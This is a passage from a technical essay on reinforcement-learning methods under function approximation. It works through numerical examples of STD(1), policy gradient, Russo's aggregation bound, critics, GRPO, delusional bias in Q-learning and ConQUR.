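where p is the probability that the policy moves to i when i and j are the alternatives. If the policy already prefers the better sibling and the values are positive, this target has the correct sign. Weaver and Baxter use this to prove that STD(1) never makes the greedy policy worse in the two-state problem. The proof covers only that problem, where just two policies are representable and the inferior one cannot get worse.

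The condition that values be positive matters more than the paper suggests. Subtracting 1 from every reward in the two-state problem leaves the same policy optimal but changes its values to −1.36 for A and −0.56 for B. The target for V(B) − V(A) is then 0.8 × (−0.56) − 0.2 × (−1.36) ≈ −0.18, which ranks A above B, so the agent leaves the optimal policy. The next evaluation reverses the ranking again, and the policy oscillates.

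Weaver and Baxter also tested the method on an acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar. TD(1) learned the opposite of the good policy it was observing, while STD(1) learned the good policy. But the approximator again had only one feature and could represent only these two policies, so this is a small test.

In the five-state problems, STD(1) gives right a lead over left of

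ρ × v(C) − (1 − ρ) × v(B) = 2ρ

where ρ is the probability of going right. This is positive in all three problems unless the agent never goes right. The method succeeds because D and E have no siblings and therefore drop out of the fit. It thus ignores exactly the states that the earlier calculation of weights showed it should ignore, and the designer does not have to identify them. It still needs long returns, because in the worst-case problem right's lead for general λ is 2λρ − (1 − λ). With λ = 0.9, the agent must already go right more than 5.6% of the time, and with λ = 0 left always leads by 1.

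Learning differences is not enough on its own. Bertsekas's differential training runs two copies of the system and learns the difference in value between their states, whether or not any decision requires comparing them. In the worst-case problem, it therefore also counts errors in the difference between E and D, and left keeps its lead of 1 for every ρ.

### Following the gradient of the return

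A policy-gradient method has no need to rank states at all. It treats the expected return as a function of the policy's parameters and changes them in the direction that increases it. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, derive the basic formula in three lines. If an outcome x has return G(x) and probability q(x), and only the probabilities depend on the parameters, then

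gradient = Σ_x G(x) ∇q(x) = Σ_x q(x) × G(x) × ∇q(x)/q(x)

The last sum is an average over outcomes that the agent observes, so the agent can estimate the gradient without knowing the transition probabilities. In a decision process, the transition probabilities cancel from the ratio ∇q/q, which leaves only the probabilities of the agent's actions.

In the worst-case problem, the expected return is 2ρ. Let θ be the agent's preference for right, with ρ = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The ratio is then 1 − ρ after going right and −ρ after going left, so the average update is proportional to

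ρ × 2 × (1 − ρ) + (1 − ρ) × 0 × (−ρ) = 2ρ(1 − ρ)

This is the update given earlier for Monte Carlo policy gradient, which favours right for every mixed policy.

Policy gradient can also adjust the parameters of a value function whose estimates determine the policy. For example, an agent in the worst-case problem could choose between left and right with a softmax over the shared values. Policy gradient would raise the value shared by C and D and lower the value shared by B and E, regardless of whether either is accurate. This method uses the same approximator as approximate policy iteration and differs only in how it sets the values.

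*Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (Russo, 2020) gives practical examples of this. After researchers applied approximate policy iteration to Tetris in 1996, several groups achieved much higher scores by searching directly for value-function parameters that led to good play. Russo cites similar findings for ambulance positioning and battery storage.

### What it costs to rely on returns

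The first drawback is variance. Suppose the last reward on both paths of the worst-case problem is 100 higher, so that going left earns 100 and going right earns 102. With ρ = ½, the update is 51 after going right and −50 after going left. The average update is still 0.5, but the standard deviation is 50.5 instead of 0.5. The agent needs about 41,000 episodes instead of 4 for the average to be twice its standard error.

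Subtracting a baseline from every return reduces this noise. Any number that does not depend on the action can be the baseline without changing the average update. With a baseline of 101, the update in this example is 0.5 after either action, so its variance is zero.

In long tasks, each action also gets credit for random rewards that came much later, which makes the gradient estimate noisy. Baxter and Bartlett's algorithm GPOMDP reduces this noise by multiplying the credit by a factor β, below 1, for each step between the action and the reward, but this biases the estimate. In the worst-case problem, the average estimate is proportional to 2β(2β − 1)ρ(1 − ρ), which is negative for β below ½ because the misleading rewards come first and the large final reward counts for too little. Baxter and Bartlett show that the bias is small if 1/(1 − β) is large compared with the time the process takes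 to become nearly independent of its starting state.

A second drawback is that the gradient can be tiny while the policy is still bad. With a step size of 0.05 in the worst-case problem, the average updates take the agent from ρ = 0.1 to ρ = ½ in about 130 episodes, but they take about 10,000 episodes to reach ½ from ρ = 0.001. If a task requires 20 correct choices between two actions and gives a reward only at the end, an agent that chooses at random gets a reward about once in a million episodes, and its update is zero in all the others.

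The method can also stop at a local optimum. Suppose the agent can stop in the first state for a reward of 0.5 or continue to a second state, where it can take a reward of 1 or leave with nothing. If it continues with probability p and takes the reward with probability q, its expected return is

0.5(1 − p) + pq

While q is below ½, following the gradient lowers p. But q rises only at a rate proportional to p, so an agent that starts with small values of both learns to stop immediately. At p = 0, no small change to the policy improves the return, although the best policy earns twice as much. With exact gradients and small steps, the return does not fall during learning, whereas approximate policy iteration can replace a good policy with a worse one.

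### A bound for aggregated states

Russo proved that, with state aggregation, the loss per period at any stationary point has a bound that does not grow with the time horizon. A stationary point is a policy from which no small permitted change increases the return to first order. If episodes start in every group of states with positive probability, this loss is at most 2e, where e is the largest difference between the action values of two states in the same group, for any action and any policy that treats the states of each group alike. The paper's abstract gives the bound as e rather than 2e.

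The proof starts from stationarity, which requires the policy to choose, in each group, an action with the highest average action value over the states it visits there. For any alternative action, the chosen one is at least as good in at least one of these states. Each action's value differs by at most e between states in the same group, so the chosen action is within 2e of the best one in every state of the group. These losses add up to at most 2e/(1 − γ) over the discounted future, or 2e per period.

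The condition on starting states rules out the trap in the last example. If some episodes begin in the second state, q has a gradient even when p is zero, and once q exceeds ½, p starts to rise. The theorem allows very small starting probabilities, but Russo notes that many policy-gradient methods then converge very slowly. He has in mind simulated tasks, where the designer can choose the starting states. The theorem concerns where the method stops and does not cover errors from estimating the gradient with limited samples.

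For approximate policy iteration, Russo constructs an example with a loss per period of at least about

γe / (4(1 − γ))

This example modifies the earlier chain, where the agent can move down or stay and incur a growing penalty. Each state now has a copy in the same group, and the penalty for staying in the copy is smaller by e. If evaluation weights the two states equally, it overestimates the value of staying in the original by e/2, just enough to make staying look as good as moving.

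The policy alternates forever between staying in all even-numbered states in one round and all odd-numbered states in the next. An agent near the top of the chain therefore moves at most once and then incurs a large penalty at every step. For γ = 0.99 and e = 1, the agent's loss approaches about 25 per period as the chain gets longer, while the theorem limits the loss of policy gradient to 2. In Russo's simulation, policy gradient reached the optimal policy. Approximate policy iteration also reached it in the second round but then moved away from it.

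For approximate value iteration with fixed weights, Van Roy had already shown in 2006 that the loss per period can grow with 1/(1 − γ). Russo cites a 2019 proof by Dong, Van Roy and Zhou that another method that learns values, an optimistic form of Q-learning with aggregated states, avoids this growth.

The theorem's guarantee can also be much weaker than the actual result. In the worst-case problem with γ = 0.9, the values of B and E differ by 2.9, so the theorem allows a loss of 5.8 per period, more than any single reward, yet policy gradient finds the optimal policy. The proof also assumes that changing one group's policy parameters does not affect the other groups, which is not true of linear approximation in general or of neural networks.

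### When a critic brings the failure back

Russo also shows that approximate policy iteration becomes a form of policy gradient if evaluation errors are weighted by how often the current policy visits each state and each update mixes only a little of the greedy policy into the old one. In a second example, he changes only the weights and keeps full greedy steps, and the algorithm still cycles between bad policies. He validated this numerically but did not write out a proof.

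This does not contradict the worst-case problem, where on-policy weights and small steps still lead to the wrong policy, because the two critics estimate different things. Russo's critic estimates the values of actions in the state where the agent chooses. A is alone in its group, so such a critic fits the complete returns exactly, 0 for left and 2 for right. Young and Sutton's critic estimates state values, and the agent looks one step ahead to compare B with C. The average update is then proportional to −ρ(1 − ρ), which moves the policy toward left.

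A critic can be inaccurate and still give the exact gradient. Suppose a policy has to treat two equally visited states alike. Going right is worth 4 in one and 0 in the other, and going left is worth 1 in both. A shared critic estimates 2 for right, which is wrong by 2 in each state. But the average value is all that matters for a policy that cannot tell the states apart, and 2 is the correct average. Konda and Tsitsiklis and, separately, Sutton and colleagues proved the general result in 2000. The critic causes no error in the gradient if it

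- estimates action values with features that match the policy's own parameters,
- fits them to the policy's true action values, for which complete returns are unbiased samples, and
- weights errors by the policy's own visits.

Most practical critics do not satisfy all three conditions. A critic used only as a baseline needs none of them, because the complete return still determines the average update. In the worst-case problem, an estimate of A's value can be wrong by any amount without changing the average update. The failure can reappear when the critic's estimate of a later state's value replaces part of the return.

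When training language models, PPO usually trains a critic, but group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for its R1 reasoning model in 2025, does not. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Because it learns no estimates for states that the model avoids, the mechanism behind the worst-case problem cannot occur. Rare rewards are still a problem. If a model solves a task once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers contains a solution only 1.6% of the time, and a group without one provides no signal. The counterexamples therefore apply to language-model training only where a critic's estimates replace later rewards. Developers publish few details about their largest training runs, so it is hard to say how common this is.

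### Choices that no single policy can make

Like approximate value iteration, Q-learning can suffer from delusional bias. In *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration*, Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier trace this bias to updates that assume incompatible actions, which no representable greedy policy would take together.

Their example has four states and two parameters. Episodes start in state 1.

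| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Estimate for action 1 | Estimate for action 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward 0.3, then to state 4 with probability 0.1, otherwise end | Go to 2 | θ₂ | 0.8θ₁ |
| 2 | End | Go to 3 | 0 | 0.8θ₁ |
| 3 | End | Go to 4 | 0 | −θ₁ |
| 4 | End | Reward 2, then end | θ₂ | −θ₁ |

Always taking action 2 would earn 2, but no θ₁ allows this, because it would have to be positive in state 2 and negative in state 3. The best representable policy takes action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 4, for an expected return of 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. This policy is greedy for θ₁ = −2 and θ₂ = 0.5, for example.

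If the data contain both actions equally often in every state, Q-learning instead converges to θ₁ ≈ −0.235 and θ₂ ≈ 0.279. In state 4, action 1 then has the higher estimate, 0.279 against 0.235, so the agent gives up the reward of 2 and its return is 0.3. One cause is the update for action 2 in state 2, which raises θ₁ to move the estimate from −0.188 towards a target of 0.235, the estimate for continuing from state 3. But a higher θ₁ lowers both the estimate for continuing from state 3, on which the target was based, and the estimate for taking the reward in state 4. Lu and colleagues show that Q-learning finds the best representable policy if it leaves out the updates that assume incompatible actions.

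Their general solution, policy-class value iteration, keeps several values for each state-action pair. Each value comes with an information set, which contains the parameter settings whose greedy policies take all the actions that the value assumes. The algorithm works as follows:

1. For a state-action pair, combine the reward with every stored value of the next states, without taking a maximum.
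2. Intersect the corresponding information sets, and delete a value if its set is empty.
3. Repeat until the values stop changing.
4. Choose the information set with the highest value in the starting state, and return a policy from it.

In the example, the value of 2 for continuing from state 3 requires a negative θ₁, but taking action 2 in state 2 requires a positive θ₁. No θ₁ satisfies both requirements, so the value of 2 never reaches state 1. The value of 0.5 for action 1 in state 1 remains.

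Lu and colleagues prove that both the algorithm and policy-class Q-learning, a version that learns from samples, find the best policy in the class. They tested both on small grids with random features. The classical methods learned policies with a return of zero in 9 of 10 runs on a 4 × 4 grid and in all 10 runs on a 5 × 5 grid. The new algorithms came close to the best possible return.

The proofs require a table with a separate entry for every state and action. The approximator only determines which policies are allowed, so it does not help the learner generalise. With n states, two actions and d linear features, the bound on the time per sweep contains the factor n^(2d), which is 10¹⁶ for 100 states and four features, though the actual number of information sets can be much smaller. For neural networks, checking whether a set of actions is compatible is NP-hard, so no efficient general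 method is known.

Policy gradient avoids incompatible choices because it evaluates only policies the agent can follow. Agarwal and colleagues describe a problem in which their policy-cover method provably finds a good policy even though the features fit only part of the problem. They expect methods with bootstrapped targets to fail there because of delusional bias, but claim only that they have no reason to believe such methods would provably succeed. Their guarantee requires the features of the well-modelled part to be orthogonal to those of the rest, so that errors cannot spread.

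### An approximate version for large networks

Su, Ooi and colleagues (2020), in *ConQUR*, replaced the exact compatibility check with a penalty. Whenever a training target assumes action a in state s′, the training error also includes

λ Σ_b max(0, Q(s′, b) − Q(s′, a))

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This encourages the network to keep preferring the actions that its earlier targets assumed. The full method also maintains several candidate networks, each with its own record of assumed actions. From time to time it creates variants of each candidate by sampling different actions for the targets, and it continues with those that have the lowest training error, including the penalty.

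Su and colleagues first added only the penalty to the deep Q-network and to double DQN, a variant that reduces overestimation. With λ = 0.5, each improved in 11 of 19 Atari games. With the best λ for each game, the deep Q-network improved in 16 games and double DQN in 17, but choosing λ after seeing the scores overstates the benefit.

They then tested the full method on 59 games, starting from trained deep Q-networks and retraining only the last layer, with up to 16 candidates. Scores rose by 189% on average, but about half of this gain came from Venture and Elevator Action, where scores rose to about 35 and 23 times their previous level. A fairer comparison is with 16 networks retrained in the same way without the penalty. Against these, ConQUR was at least 10% better in 16 games, 1% to 10% better in 19, about equal in 16, and more than 1% worse in 8.

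Su and colleagues take such improvements as strong evidence that ordinary deep Q-networks suffer from delusional bias. The comparison with retrained networks supports this, because both methods use the same fixed features. But the penalty also generally discourages changing the greedy action, so more stable training could explain part of the improvement.

Requiring compatible actions does not solve the worst-case problem, because the agent makes only one decision in it, so all its assumed actions are already compatible. Policy-class value iteration would go right, but only because it stores the values of B, C, D and E separately. ConQUR's penalty does not apply to A, because episodes start there and no training target uses an assumed action there. With shared values, the learner would still go left.
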